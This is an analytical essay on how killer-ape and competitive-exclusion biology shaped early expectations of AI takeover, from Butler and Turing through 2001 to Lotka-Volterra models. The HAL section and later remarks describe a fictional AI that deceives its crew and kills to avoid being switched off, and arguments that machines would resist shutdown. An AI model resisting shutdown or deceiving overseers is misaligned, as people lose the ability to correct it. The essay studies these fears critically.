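# How outdated scientific narratives about competition shaped early AI risk expectations

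## The claim and how to test it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, hold decisive control over the future. Writers have predicted something like this since the 1860s, and between about 1950 and 2014 the prediction moved from satire and science fiction into essays by mathematicians, engineers and philosophers. In some well-known scientific accounts of human origins and ecology from the same period, the stronger kind won by conquest. According to the killer-ape hypothesis, hunting and killing with weapons made our ancestors human. In other accounts, superior species eliminated inferior ones, and modern humans exterminated their rivals.

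The claim is that this science of competition, which researchers have since revised, helped shape early expectations of conflict between humans and machines. If so, part of the fear of AI may be outdated biology applied to computers. "Outdated" here means revised, and some parts of the old science survive. For example, ecologists still accept competitive exclusion, the principle that two species limited by exactly the same resources cannot coexist indefinitely. The revisions do not weaken arguments that rest on the surviving parts.

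People who study fears about AI disagree about how much those fears draw on biology. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that scenarios of existential risk assume AI will have drives toward self-preservation, dominance and competition for resources. He argues that organisms evolved these drives and that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, lack them. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry wants people who discuss AI risk to draw on evolutionary biology more than they do now. Both could be right if the biology in the debate consists mostly of unstated assumptions that people absorbed from older stories and seldom argue for.

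### Four things that often run together

Shops on an ordinary street compete for customers, and one can displace another, without violent conquest or a desire to dominate. These four things are easy to conflate because they occur together in many histories of war and empire.

Two bakeries on the same street compete for a resource, their customers. They can do so for forty years with both shops open and neither baker wanting to run the other's. Then a quarry opens nearby, and its dust keeps customers away until one bakery closes. That baker has been displaced, which means losing a place or livelihood to another, with or without violence. Yet the quarry's owners wanted neither the customers nor the premises. Violent conquest doesn't require business rivalry either. Neighbours who wrongly believe that the remaining baker is poisoning the bread might storm the shop out of fear, then force the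 baker to keep working there under guard. And the owner of the shoe shop may spend a lifetime wanting to give orders to the whole street without ever doing so.

Evidence for any one of these is therefore weak evidence for the others. For example, a forecast that machines will take over most paid work is a forecast of displacement, and inferring a war from it requires further premises. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, gives a careful example of such a further step in its discussion of aliens. It argues that alien life forms may well share human vices such as a hunger for dominance, because natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and altruism evolves only under specific conditions. The paper thus infers a present desire from past competition, but it exempts any aliens that have completely left their evolutionary origins behind.

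### Early expectations of machine rule

The idea that machines will succeed humans is older than the mid-century science.

- 1863: Samuel Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, predicts that machines will be humanity's successors "in the supremacy of the earth".
- 1872: Butler, now back in England, expands the letter into three chapters of the novel *Erewhon*. Machines there prey on their makers like parasites, and human bodies may degenerate for want of use.
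- 1879: The novelist George Eliot imagines unconscious machines that repair and reproduce themselves, take over even the most skilled work and finally replace humanity.
- 1951: The mathematician Alan Turing tells British radio listeners to expect machines to take control, and mentions *Erewhon*.
- 1960 and 1965: The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good warn that people may lose control of machines that outperform them.
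- 1968: Arthur C. Clarke and Stanley Kubrick put an ape's first weapon and a murderous computer into the same film, *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
- Around 2000: The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Bill Joy liken the arrival of robots to an ancient wave of extinctions in South America.
- 2008 and 2014: The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that almost any goal would give a machine reason to acquire resources.

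Butler wrote some ninety years before the killer-ape hypothesis took shape, and Turing spoke before it had reached the general public, so neither can have taken the idea of machine succession from it. But biology still influenced Butler's thinking. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, he had obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in New Zealand and was working out its implications. He considered more than one answer, and in 1865, two years after the first letter, he published another that treated machines as extensions of the human body instead of a competing species.

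### Roles in an argument and evidence of influence

A scientific story can play three roles in an argument about machines. It can be a premise that the conclusion depends on, as in "superior species always eliminate inferior ones, machines will be superior, therefore machines will eliminate us." It can illustrate a conclusion the author reached by other means, in which case a different illustration would do as well. Or it can inspire the argument, in which case it need not appear in the text. Inspiration often works through a prior, meaning what someone expects before looking at the particular case. For example, a person brought up on tales of conquest may expect machines to conquer us before hearing any argument about them.

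Evidence that a story influenced an author comes in three grades. The strongest is a citation, the next is a record that the author had read the work, and the weakest is a resemblance. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) documents all three for Turing's debt to Butler. Turing listed the machine chapters of Butler's novel *Erewhon* in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence and named the book in a 1951 broadcast. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of the novel in his late teens, and thought it had possibly started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. In a 1948 report, without mentioning Butler, Turing compared the unwelcome prospect of intelligent machines with that of "our being superseded by some other animal species".

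The 1948 passage would prove little by itself, as George Eliot's case shows. Butler believed that she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. But Eliot had read Darwin's book within days of its publication, and both Darwin and the evolutionary philosopher Herbert Spencer were her friends. *Babbage Meets Darwin* therefore describes it as perfectly possible that she reached the same ideas independently.

A citation alone doesn't show whether a story supports an argument or only illustrates it. In the 1951 broadcast Turing reasons that machine thinking would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", that the machines would not die, and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concludes that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Butler only illustrates this conclusion. The argument would be no weaker without him, but it has a gap, because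 Turing does not explain why cleverer machines would seek control or how they would get it. In another broadcast that year he allowed that people might keep machines subservient by switching off the power "at strategic moments", and compared the danger with that of being superseded by the pig or the rat. Gonçalves reads these remarks as satire on intellectuals who feared for their rank, though he also thinks Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible. If the remarks are satire, the broadcasts are poor evidence that Turing expected a war.

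### The dependence test, tried on Butler

To find out whether a story is a premise, one can apply a dependence test: write the argument as premises, strike out or update the one taken from old science, and see whether the conclusion still follows. Butler's letter of 1863 suits a first trial because it is short and full of biology. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machines are developing far faster than animals and plants.
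2. Human choice does among machines what natural selection does among living things.
3. People keep making machines better at regulating themselves and acting on their own, and this ability will do for machines what intellect did for humans.
4. People depend on machines more each day, and more of them spend their lives tending machines.
5. The kind with the greater powers rules the others, as humans rule horses and dogs. (Butler assumes this without stating it.)

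Butler concludes that machines will one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", with humans as their domestic animals.

The second premise comes from Darwin. Natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many successors they leave because of those traits. Butler knew that his machines did not fit this description. He wrote that their usefulness to people had "played that part". He describes something closer to domestication, in which a breeder decides which variants reproduce, with humans as the breeders for now. An updated premise would state only that engineers and buyers keep the better designs and drop the worse. Machines would still improve just as fast and the rest of the argument would be unchanged, so the Darwinian language in this premise was only an illustration.

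To conclude that machines will become supreme, Butler needs the fifth premise, the generalisation from humans and their animals, or a substitute for it. The first four premises establish only that machines will become very capable and that people will be unable to do without them. Such dependence does not imply rule, since people also cannot do without wheat, which does not rule them. Butler himself insists that the dependence is mutual, because machines rely on people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. The end of the letter contains a possible substitute for the fifth premise. Butler argues there that if people find it impossible to destroy their machines, this very fact proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This argument about becoming unable to turn back needs no biology, though calling the condition servitude still assumes a good deal.

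The mid-century picture of conquest does not appear in the letter. Butler's future machines know no jealousy or avarice, and "Ambition will never torture them". They will treat people kindly because they need them, and so cannot kill and eat them as people do sheep. The machines displace humans from the top, but Butler predicts no attack and no desire to dominate. The only call to arms is on behalf of the humans, when he urges "war to the death" against every machine.

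Butler may not have meant his argument about machines seriously. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory in *Erewhon* "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it for fun, then used it to show how plausible an argument can become with a little ingenuity and distortion. In the preface to the novel's second edition (reproduced by NZETC, a New Zealand collection of electronic texts), he described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

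### What a bad origin can show

Butler's disavowal does not refute the theory. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, traces the term to a warning against confusing how a scientist came upon a theory with the grounds for accepting it. He gives the example of the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Someone who relies on it has no good reason for the resulting belief, but the toy is right half the time, so its use is no evidence that the belief is false. A belief's origin is evidence against it only if the source is wrong much more often than right, and such sources are rare. Even if every early forecast of human-machine conflict had been based on a book about killer apes, an AI takeover could still happen.

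The origins of a belief can still bear on how much confidence it deserves, as Boudry argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this fact to argue against similar bans elsewhere. The history is irrelevant because the independent evidence that smoking does harm is overwhelming. But if a friend with persecutory delusions says the CIA is tapping his phone, nobody would take his word for it, even though it might be true, because his delusions explain the belief so well. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that origins can also justify confidence. People who cannot check the chess computer Deep Blue's moves trust them because they understand how the program finds them.

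Forecasts of AI takeover fall somewhere between the smoking ban and the tapped phone. Nobody has observed a takeover, so there is nothing like the medical evidence on tobacco, but there are explicit arguments to inspect. The dependence test checks whether these arguments provide the independent justification that Boudry asks for. If the conclusion still holds without the old science, the idea's origin is only of historical interest. Otherwise, the critic can object that the argument has lost a premise, without appealing to the idea's origin. Origins matter most for premises that seem too obvious to defend, such as Butler's fifth, because they may seem obvious only because old stories have made them familiar.

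### Evolutionary language in writing about AI

*Darwin in the machine* (Nugen, 2025), published in *AI & Society*, examines how such language gets into AI research. It compares narratives from three fields: evolutionary computing, in which programs breed and select candidate solutions to a problem; Artificial Life, which attempts to reproduce lifelike processes in machines; and the study of existential risk. Nugen analyses how and why writers in each field adapt evolutionary terms and concepts, with particular attention to wording that presents AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals. Nugen finds that AI researchers have long drawn on evolution to design algorithms and predict how they will change, and that they occasionally recast AI as a non-human species under the same evolutionary pressures as organisms. In doing so they detach the biology from the wider scholarly debate about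 it, which may mislead the public about both AI and evolution. Nugen recommends that researchers set limits to the analogy and work with other disciplines to correct misinformation.

A comparison of this kind is good evidence that the language is in use, but only an argument's premises can show whether the argument needs it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, which include some of these premises. Seven chains, from six speakers, end with AI as humanity's "successor species". In outline, AI reaches human-level ability, humans no longer contribute anything necessary, and AI systems copy themselves, operate independently and take over the dominant role on Earth. That reasoning would be the same without the word "species". Only two chains, both from one speaker, use competitive selection as a premise. In these, selection favours entities that are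 more capable, more aggressive or better at copying themselves, so AI displaces biological humans. The numbers are small, but the conclusion of these two chains is only as sound as their biological premise about what selection favours.

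## The killer-ape account of human origins and its influence on stories about machines

Raymond Dart, an anatomist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, was an influential advocate of the belief that selection favours the more aggressive kind, long before anyone applied that belief to AI. His 1953 paper "The Predatory Transition from Ape to Man" set out the killer-ape hypothesis. In his version, our ancestors killed one another as well as other animals. He based the hypothesis largely on about seven thousand broken bones from a South African cave. Within fifteen years it had appeared in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

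### Dart's inference from the bones

Dart became famous in 1925 for describing the skull of a child from Taung, in South Africa. He named its species *Australopithecus africanus* and claimed that its features were intermediate between those of apes and humans. The same deposit contained bones of baboons, tortoises, rodents and other small animals, and by 1929 Dart had concluded that they were the remains of a meat-eating ape's meals. Five years later he attributed holes in baboon skulls from Taung to blows from clubs and stones.

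Most of his evidence came later, from the Makapansgat Limeworks, a cave where miners had blasted out and dumped large amounts of fossil-bearing rock. Dart's helpers chipped 7,159 pieces of bone out of it. C. K. Brain, a South African scientist who spent forty years on the questions Dart had raised, described the collection in a memoir that Pickering, Schick and Toth published in *Breathing Life into Fossils* (2007). Nearly 92% of the 4,560 identifiable pieces came from antelopes and their relatives. The collection represented 293 antelopes, 45 baboons and only five australopithecines, as anthropologists call *Australopithecus* and its close relatives. Dart reasoned roughly as follows:

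1. Some creature had carried the bones into the cave. Dart considered the bone-collecting hyena a myth, and he doubted that hyenas or leopards could have dragged in giraffes and rhinoceroses or systematically killed other carnivores. That left the australopithecines.
2. Some parts of the skeleton were common and others almost absent. The lower end of the antelope's upper arm bone, the humerus, was ten times as common as the upper end. Baboons and carnivores had left little but skulls. Dart inferred that the australopithecines had kept the parts they wanted and abandoned the rest where the animal died.
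3. The parts they kept would have made good implements. A humerus could serve as a club, and a jaw with its teeth as a saw.
4. Many skulls had small, sharply defined dents. A specialist in forensic medicine told Dart that falling rock crushes a whole head or body, so Dart took the dents for blows from weapons. He reported such damage on 80% of 58 baboon skulls from three caves.
5. Australopithecine bones lay among the food remains and had similar damage. Dart concluded that the australopithecines had killed and eaten one another.

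The last step depended on a few specimens. The most famous was the lower jaw of an adolescent about as mature as a twelve-year-old human. It had lost its front teeth, and cracks ran through the bone from a point left of the midline. Dart thought someone had struck the face with a bludgeon, probably in a fight. He also thought the victim died almost at once, because the broken edges showed no healing.

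Dart then moved from fossils to history, writing that the "blood-bespattered, slaughter-gutted archives of human history", from ancient Egypt to the Second World War, showed the same bloodlust that had separated our ancestors from the apes. Brain found this style odd in a scientific paper, and when he asked Dart what he hoped to achieve by it, Dart replied, "That will get 'em talking!"

### How the theory reached the public

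Robert Ardrey, an American playwright and screenwriter, met Dart in 1955 and turned his ideas into a bestseller, *African Genesis* (1961). Man had emerged from the apes, Ardrey wrote, "for one reason only: because he was a killer". He claimed that the weapon "had fathered the man", and not the other way round as others held, because those who made and used the best weapons survived to have descendants. He believed that the resulting instinct was still at work and took its purest form in teenage street gangs like those of the musical *West Side Story*.

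The science journalist Rensberger (1973), in *The Killer Ape is Dead*, traces some of the book's mood to Ardrey's travels. Ardrey first went to Africa to report on the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya, where frightened white settlers told him stories of ritual murder. Ardrey was also more confident about the fossils than the evidence allowed. He admitted that not every damaged skull proved deliberate violence, but he thought a juryman's common sense was enough to conclude that the adolescent with the broken jaw had been murdered. Rensberger points out that the jaw can't establish the cause of death, since a more vital organ may have failed first.

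Ardrey also had a political purpose. *Apes In Science Fiction* (Endersby, 2021) explains that he blamed many of the world's troubles on the belief, which he traced to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, that people are naturally good and that civilisation corrupts them. He argued that if competition comes from our animal ancestors, abolishing private property will not remove it. Ardrey accepted that generosity and cooperation had evolved too, but he objected to people who thought new laws or a new school curriculum could banish aggression.

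Two other writers helped make the killer ape a general theory of human nature. Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian student of animal behaviour, published *On Aggression* in 1963, and the British zoologist Desmond Morris published *The Naked Ape* in 1967. Ardrey's second book on the subject, *The Territorial Imperative*, came out between them. Erika Milam's *Creatures of Cain* is a history of the theory's rise and fall in Cold War America. In a review of the book, Holmes (2019) writes that the three men differed in emphasis and rigour, but all traced behaviour from tool use to social relations back to an impulse to violence, chiefly in men. They wrote for the public when Americans were buying many cheap paperbacks about science, and when films, television and specialised magazines gave provocative ideas more outlets. By the early 1970s many Americans knew the theory, including many who disputed it.

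Nuclear weapons made the subject urgent. *The Myth of Progress* (Poole, 2018), a history of the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, quotes the archaeologist Louis Leakey's worry in 1960 that the human brain had made us capable of destroying our own species with atom bombs. In 1967 American anthropologists held a well-publicised conference on aggression and war. Yet Leakey and other professionals rejected Dart's claims, and most of the leading experts Rensberger consulted said that their field had never accepted the killer-ape theory. Storytellers who borrowed it were therefore using a popular theory that scientists already disputed, and its later failure did not overturn a scientific consensus.

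### Goats, leopards and the broken skulls

In his second step, Dart assumed that an ordinary heap of bones would contain all parts of the skeleton in roughly equal numbers. Brain found a test of this assumption by accident when he visited the Namib Desert in 1965 and noticed goat bones lying around the villages of Nama herders. He eventually collected 2,373 pieces from at least 64 goats. He knew that people ate the goats and threw the remains to their dogs, and that nobody was choosing bones for tools.

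The goats nevertheless showed the same kind of imbalance as Dart's antelopes. The lower end of the humerus had survived in 64% of cases, but Brain found no upper ends. The lower end is roughly as dense as water and fuses to the shaft when a goat is about a year old. The upper end is spongy, with about 0.6 times the density of water, and does not fuse until about three years. Dogs can therefore chew up the top of a young goat's humerus but not the bottom. When Brain ranked the parts of the goat skeleton by how often they survived, the Makapansgat antelopes followed a very similar order. Chewing can thus produce the pattern that Dart had explained by deliberate choice, although this does not prove that australopithecines never used bone clubs.

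Brain found equally ordinary explanations for much of the rest. Around the villages he picked up pointed, polished bones that looked just like tools, but the Nama told him they used no bone tools. Goats' hooves had churned the sand and polished the bones lying in it. Leopards in Namibian caves ate everything but the heads of small mammals called hyraxes, and brown hyenas left the undamaged skulls of jackals and foxes in their dens, so skulls could accumulate without head-hunters. Other researchers established that three African hyena species collect bones in large numbers.

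In *An Attempt to Reconstruct the Behaviour of Australopithecines* (1972), Brain reviewed the alleged murder victims and their dented skulls one by one. Dart had considered falling rock as a cause of the dents, but not the slow pressure of sediment that contains stones. This pressure can cave in a buried skull where a stone lies against it and leave the rest intact. Brain showed a fossil leopard skull with part of the stone that dented it still in place. Miners had blasted many of the australopithecine specimens out of the rock, so no one could check what had lain beside them.

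One skull, from a child found at Swartkrans, another South African cave, did preserve signs of a killing. It had two small round holes in the back. Ardrey had called this a case of "intentional, armed assault" because he believed no carnivore has canine teeth so close together. But the holes were as far apart as the lower canines of a fossil leopard from the same deposit. Leopards often carry a dead baboon by the head, with their upper teeth in its face and their lower teeth in the back of its skull, and Brain concluded that one had carried the child into the cave the same way. He assigned the child to *Paranthropus*, a heavily built side branch of the human family, but some anthropologists now think it belonged to our own genus, *Homo*.

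Brain inferred from the whole Swartkrans collection that hominins, humans and their extinct relatives, sheltered in the cave entrance on cold nights, where leopards and sabre-toothed cats hunted them. Archaeology Magazine's *Smallest Human Relative May Have Been Eaten By Leopard* (2025) describes a newer find that fits this account, an adult female *Paranthropus* three feet four inches tall whose bones carry tooth marks that researchers attribute to a leopard. The Taung child may also have encountered a predator. The bibliography of New World Encyclopedia's *Raymond Dart* lists a 2006 paper by Lee Berger on damage to the child's skull by a predatory bird.

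Evidence that leopards ate our relatives did not show whether those relatives were violent toward one another. Brain concluded in 1972 that all the damage could have had causes other than violence between australopithecines, and he left open whether they killed each other. Dart took the criticism well. When Brain brought the goat bones to his laboratory, Dart fell silent for a few minutes and then said, "This is wonderful". A few days later he nominated Brain for an award, though Brain doubted that Dart ever really gave up his belief in bloodthirsty ancestors.

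### Hunting, raiding and early war

Parts of the killer-ape story survived, since our ancestors did come to eat meat and hunt. At Swartkrans, bones with cut marks appear alongside repeated traces of fire in a layer about a million years old, and Brain thought fire was what first made it safe to bring meat to the cave. The site also yielded real bone tools, though their owners probably used them for digging, which Dart called the most unromantic explanation he had ever heard. Richard Leakey, son of Louis, told Rensberger that the evidence for a predatory early hominin was sound, but that a predator is not a killer in Ardrey's sense. Lions, for example, hunt zebras but have no particular urge to kill other lions.

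The evidence on chimpanzees now fits Dart's account better than it once did. In December 1973 Rensberger wrote that chimpanzees and gorillas were remarkably amicable. The following month, researchers at Gombe, in Tanzania, recorded the first of a series of attacks in which the males of one chimpanzee community destroyed a neighbouring one. Forty years later, Michael Wilson and colleagues pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and counted 152 killings, of which observers had witnessed 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. About two-thirds were attacks on members of another community, and the attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. The study also covered four communities of bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and found one suspected killing. The common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos could have resembled either ape.

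According to Milam, as Holmes reports, the killer-ape theory fell when primatologists showed that humans are hardly alone in their murderous behaviour. Dart had claimed that killing separated our ancestors from the other apes, but if chimpanzees also kill, killing cannot be what made us human. The discovery made violence look older and less distinctively human. It also showed that killing did not depend on weapons, since chimpanzees kill with their hands and teeth. The theory's biological determinism survived in the genetic arguments of sociobiology, a field that explains social behaviour by natural selection.

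Archaeologists have also found unmistakable violence among prehistoric people who lived much later than Dart's cases. Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues reported in 2021 that 41 of 61 skeletons from Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan at least 13,400 years old, had injuries. Some had healed, which suggests repeated fighting rather than one massacre. At Nataruk in Kenya, a site about 10,000 years old, Marta Mirazón Lahr and colleagues found signs of violent death on ten of the twelve skeletons that were still in one piece. Other researchers have questioned whether some of the Nataruk damage happened after death, which was also the problem with Dart's skulls. Neither site can show that killing made our ancestors human, because the people found there were already modern humans.

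The evidence supports the expectation that primates will sometimes kill their neighbours when they have something to gain and little to fear. It gives much less support to Ardrey's idea that intelligence grew out of killing. Brain conjectured almost the reverse, that the need to escape predators was one of the pressures that favoured larger brains, though he thought hunting mattered later as well.

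### From *African Genesis* to *2001*

The best-documented example of the killer-ape account influencing a story about machines is *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Stanley Kubrick directed the film and wrote it with the science-fiction author Arthur C. Clarke. It opens in Africa, where a band of starving ape-men encounters a black monolith left by aliens. One of them discovers that a bone can be a weapon. The band begins to hunt, and at a water hole its leader clubs a rival to death. He throws the bone into the air, and the film cuts to a white spacecraft in orbit, which is a nuclear bomb in an early draft of the screenplay.

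Direct evidence shows Ardrey's influence on the film. Poole, who worked in Kubrick's and Clarke's archives, found that both men read *African Genesis* and a book by Louis Leakey while they developed the story. In May 1967, shortly before filming the opening, Kubrick wrote a new version of the scene with a voice-over that reproduced large parts of Ardrey's text, including the sentence that explains human origins by killing. He later dropped all narration, so none of Ardrey's words remain in the film. Kubrick still cited Ardrey in 1972, when he defended his next film, *A Clockwork Orange*.

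Clarke used the same material differently. In his early drafts, the ape-men are already violent but fight poorly, and the aliens teach them to hunt. A better diet then gives them time to socialise and eventually to become human. In the published novel, they scare off a rival band by parading a leopard's head on a stick. Kubrick objected because he wanted ape-men who hardly fought until the monolith came, so that violence and weapons would arrive together. Clarke wrote that "the toolmakers had been remade by their own tools". Poole reads this as Ardrey's line about the weapon fathering the man, with technology in place of violence.

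Clarke had already applied the same starting point to machines in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book of predictions. He argued that using tools had changed the ape-men until they evolved into their successors, modern humans, and that humans had now invented a tool that would succeed them, the thinking machine. This argument does not depend on the ape-men having been killers. Dart was also not the only source for the idea that tools shaped human evolution. Kenneth Oakley of the British Museum had set it out in *Man the Tool-maker* in 1950.

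Clarke's comparison between ape-men and machines is the weak point of his argument. The ape-men were succeeded by their own descendants, whose bodies had changed over many generations of tool use. In Clarke's forecast the tool itself takes over, and the example of stone axes does not show that tools do this. He therefore needs a separate claim that machines will come to think better than people and that the better thinkers will take the leading place. Butler's letter had the same gap. Clarke did not expect a war, however. In the same chapter he dismissed the popular picture of hostile machines as absurd, and said that people who believed in it were projecting their own aggressive instincts, inherited from the jungle. Critics of AI risk still make this objection, though Clarke made it while predicting that machines would succeed people.

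### Why HAL kills

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It wrongly reports that a piece of equipment is about to fail. The two waking astronauts agree in private to disconnect it, but HAL reads their lips through a window. It kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, and the survivor, David Bowman, then shuts it down. The film explains little of this in words. Clarke's novel explains much more, as Aoto (2017), in *The Ascent of Man*, shows, and its account comes down to these steps:

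1. HAL's builders designed it to give accurate information, but its programmers also ordered it to hide the mission's true purpose from the crew.
2. The strain of keeping the secret causes HAL to make mistakes.
3. The mistakes lead the astronauts to plan to disconnect it.
4. HAL regards disconnection as death and will kill to prevent it.
5. HAL controls the ship, so it is able to kill.

None of these premises concerns human ancestry, so HAL would have the same orders and the same reason to act on them if Dart had never proposed the killer-ape account. By the dependence test, the killer ape is therefore not a premise of HAL's story, although both appear in the same film. Clarke also has HAL decide on the murders without rancour.

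The fourth premise is the doubtful one. A computer has no obvious reason to think of being switched off as death, and Clarke gave HAL a very human mind, so Heylighen's complaint that writers give machines the drives of organisms is partly justified here. But Clarke also gives HAL a second motive, which he does not separate from the fear of death. HAL intends to complete the mission alone, under orders for an emergency, and cannot do so if the astronauts disconnect it. A machine could therefore resist disconnection without fearing death.

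The novel is an imperfect guide to the film. Aoto relies on it because Kubrick helped write it and, in Aoto's view, agreed to its contents. But Poole's archival evidence shows that Kubrick told Clarke the chapter on human progress after the ape-men was "a very bad chapter" and should come out, and that Clarke published it anyway. A viewer who has not read the novel may reasonably connect the bone with the murderous computer, and Aoto notes that many critics grouped the two together as the dark side of technology. Kubrick encouraged such readings when he told an interviewer that all technology grew out of the discovery of the "tool-weapon". But that claim about the origin of technology does not explain why a computer would kill. Poole sees the ancient violence of the opening in Bowman's "vengeful advance upon the computer" that has just tried to kill him.

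### The film and the researchers

Some influence ran from researchers to the film. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and I. J. Good both advised the production. In Clarke's novel, the two discover in the 1980s how to make artificial neural networks grow automatically. In 1965, while the film was in preparation, Good published his argument that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. He warned that the first such machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His warning concerned a machine's ability to improve machines, and he could not have taken it from the film, which had not yet been released. Turing's broadcasts and Wiener's warning came even earlier.

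The effect of *2001: A Space Odyssey* on AI researchers is harder to establish. In 1997 the computer scientist David Stork edited *HAL's Legacy*, in which specialists compared HAL's chess, speech and lip-reading with what real computers could do. The book is good evidence that HAL became a yardstick for machine ability, but much weaker evidence that the film made anyone in the field expect machines to turn on people. Better evidence would be a record that a particular researcher changed a forecast after seeing HAL, something like Turing's mother's memory of him reading *Erewhon*. Poole and Aoto document the film's sources and meaning, but not its influence on researchers.

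Later arguments that a machine would resist being switched off because it could not otherwise reach its goal resemble HAL's position. But anyone who asks what a machine with a task would do about an off switch can reach the same answer without having seen the film. HAL may still have made that answer easier to imagine, and its glowing red lens may have given many people an image to associate with it.

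## Competitive exclusion: when one species drives out another

In competitive exclusion, one species can eliminate another simply by living on the same food, without the violence central to the killer-ape account. But the principle holds only under conditions that popular versions left out.

### Gause's test tubes

The Soviet biologist Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in small tubes of salt water. He started with twenty cells of each species and gave them a fixed daily ration of bacteria. Every day he changed the liquid to stop waste from building up, and he removed a tenth of the population to count it. When each species grew alone on the same ration, *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum*, which has larger cells, levelled off at 64.

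When the two species shared a tube, both populations grew for about five days, until together they were eating the whole ration. After that, one could grow only if the other shrank. Each time Gause removed a tenth of the cells, he freed a little food, and *P. aurelia*, which multiplied faster, took more than its share. *P. caudatum* dwindled and disappeared, though no cell had attacked another.

Changing the conditions could reverse the advantage. The bacterium that Gause used as food gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* bred faster, but *P. aurelia* still better tolerated the waste in a crowded tube. Which species displaced the other then depended on whether fast breeding or tolerance of waste mattered more. In the first days, before the two species became rivals, *P. caudatum* grew better with *P. aurelia* than alone, apparently because together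 they thinned the bacteria to a healthier density.

Gause also tested a third species, *P. bursaria*. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure on these experiments, *P. caudatum* died out when grown with *P. aurelia* but survived when grown with *P. bursaria*. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* fed mainly on floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast.

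### Hardin's statement of the principle

Gause drew no general law from his tubes. British ecologists did it for him, and argued about it at a symposium in 1944, where one speaker listed many similar species that seemed to live and feed side by side. The American biologist Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, reduced the law to four words: "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He meant roughly that one population will completely displace another if three conditions hold:

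1. The two populations do not interbreed and occupy exactly the same niche, which means that they make their living in the same way.
2. They live in the same territory.
3. One of them multiplies at least slightly faster than the other.

Hardin thought we could assume the third condition, because no two real processes are exactly equal. He compared the situation to an odd bank with two customers, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each customer's savings. After enough rounds, the customer with the higher rate has all the money, without having taken any from the other.

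### The Lotka-Volterra equations

Hardin's principle covers only complete competitors, and most species overlap in part. Two mathematicians, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, had already worked out equations that handle any degree of overlap. A course handout, the University of South Carolina's *Models in which two populations interact* (2011), writes them like this:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

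dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁) / K₂

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of the two species, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those numbers change over time, t.
- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each species would multiply if nothing held it back.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers at which each species would level off if it had the place to itself.
- α is the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1, measured against the effect of one more member of species 1. If α is 0.5, two members of species 2 use up as much of what species 1 needs as one member of species 1 does.
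- β is the same thing in the other direction, the effect of species 1 on species 2.

To see who survives, suppose that species 1 has filled the habitat and a few members of species 2 arrive. The residents already take up βK₁ of the newcomers' places, so the newcomers can increase only if K₂ is greater than βK₁. By the same reasoning, species 1 can recover from small numbers only if K₁ is greater than αK₂. If both conditions hold, neither species can push the other out, and they settle at these numbers:

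N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂) / (1 − αβ)

N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁) / (1 − αβ)

If species 1 and 2 have carrying capacities of 1,000 and 800, and both coefficients are 0.5, a thousand members of species 1 take up 500 of species 2's 800 places, which leaves room for 300 newcomers. The two species then coexist, with populations of 600 / 0.75 = 800 for species 1 and 300 / 0.75 = 400 for species 2. If both coefficients are 0.9 instead, the same thousand residents take up 900 places, more than the 800 that species 2 has, so any newcomers die out. They die out because the two species' needs overlap more, even though species 1 is no better at living in this habitat than before.

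Other coefficients give other results with the same two carrying capacities:

| α (effect of 2 on 1) | β (effect of 1 on 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both survive, at 800 and 400 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Only species 1 survives, at 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Only species 2 survives, at 800 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | One survives, depending on the starting numbers |

In the third row, the species with the lower carrying capacity drives out the other because each of its members does more harm to its rival. The table therefore doesn't support the idea that a species can be superior in general. Competition can also harm species that coexist. In the first row, species 2 survives indefinitely, but with half the numbers it would have had alone.

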